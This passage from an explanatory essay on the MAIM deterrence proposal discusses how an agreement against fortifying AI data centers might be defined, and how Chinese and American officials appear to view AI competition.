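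The 1972 treaty that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take as their model limited missiles that shoot down other missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each count from satellites. It did not restrict concrete shelters or evacuation. An understanding against fortifying data centers would have to limit passive defense, which that treaty left out. It would also have to define how thick a roof must be to count as a fortification, at a time when owners have good reason to build thicker roofs against drones.

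### What Chinese and American officials seem to think

Much of the English-language argument about how China would react is speculation by Americans. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three inventors of MAIM, predicted that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as aware of AI's strategic importance as American ones. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither rests on a statement by a Chinese official.

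Mazarr's account of Chinese thinking is secondhand, but it is calmer. Most of the reports he relies on say that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that they do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Two governments that think this way have little reason to bomb a fortified AI site. Mazarr adds that this could change if a single obvious threshold appeared.

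The American response to one group of Chinese sites has so far focused on chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in data centers in the country's western deserts, although American rules barred the sale of those chips to China. Washington wanted to know whether China could have obtained so many, and how. The sites were remote and above ground, so they met two of MAIM's conditions without any agreement to do so. A rival worried about chips wants to count those inside the building, and rock over the site would make that harder even if the rival never meant to bomb it.
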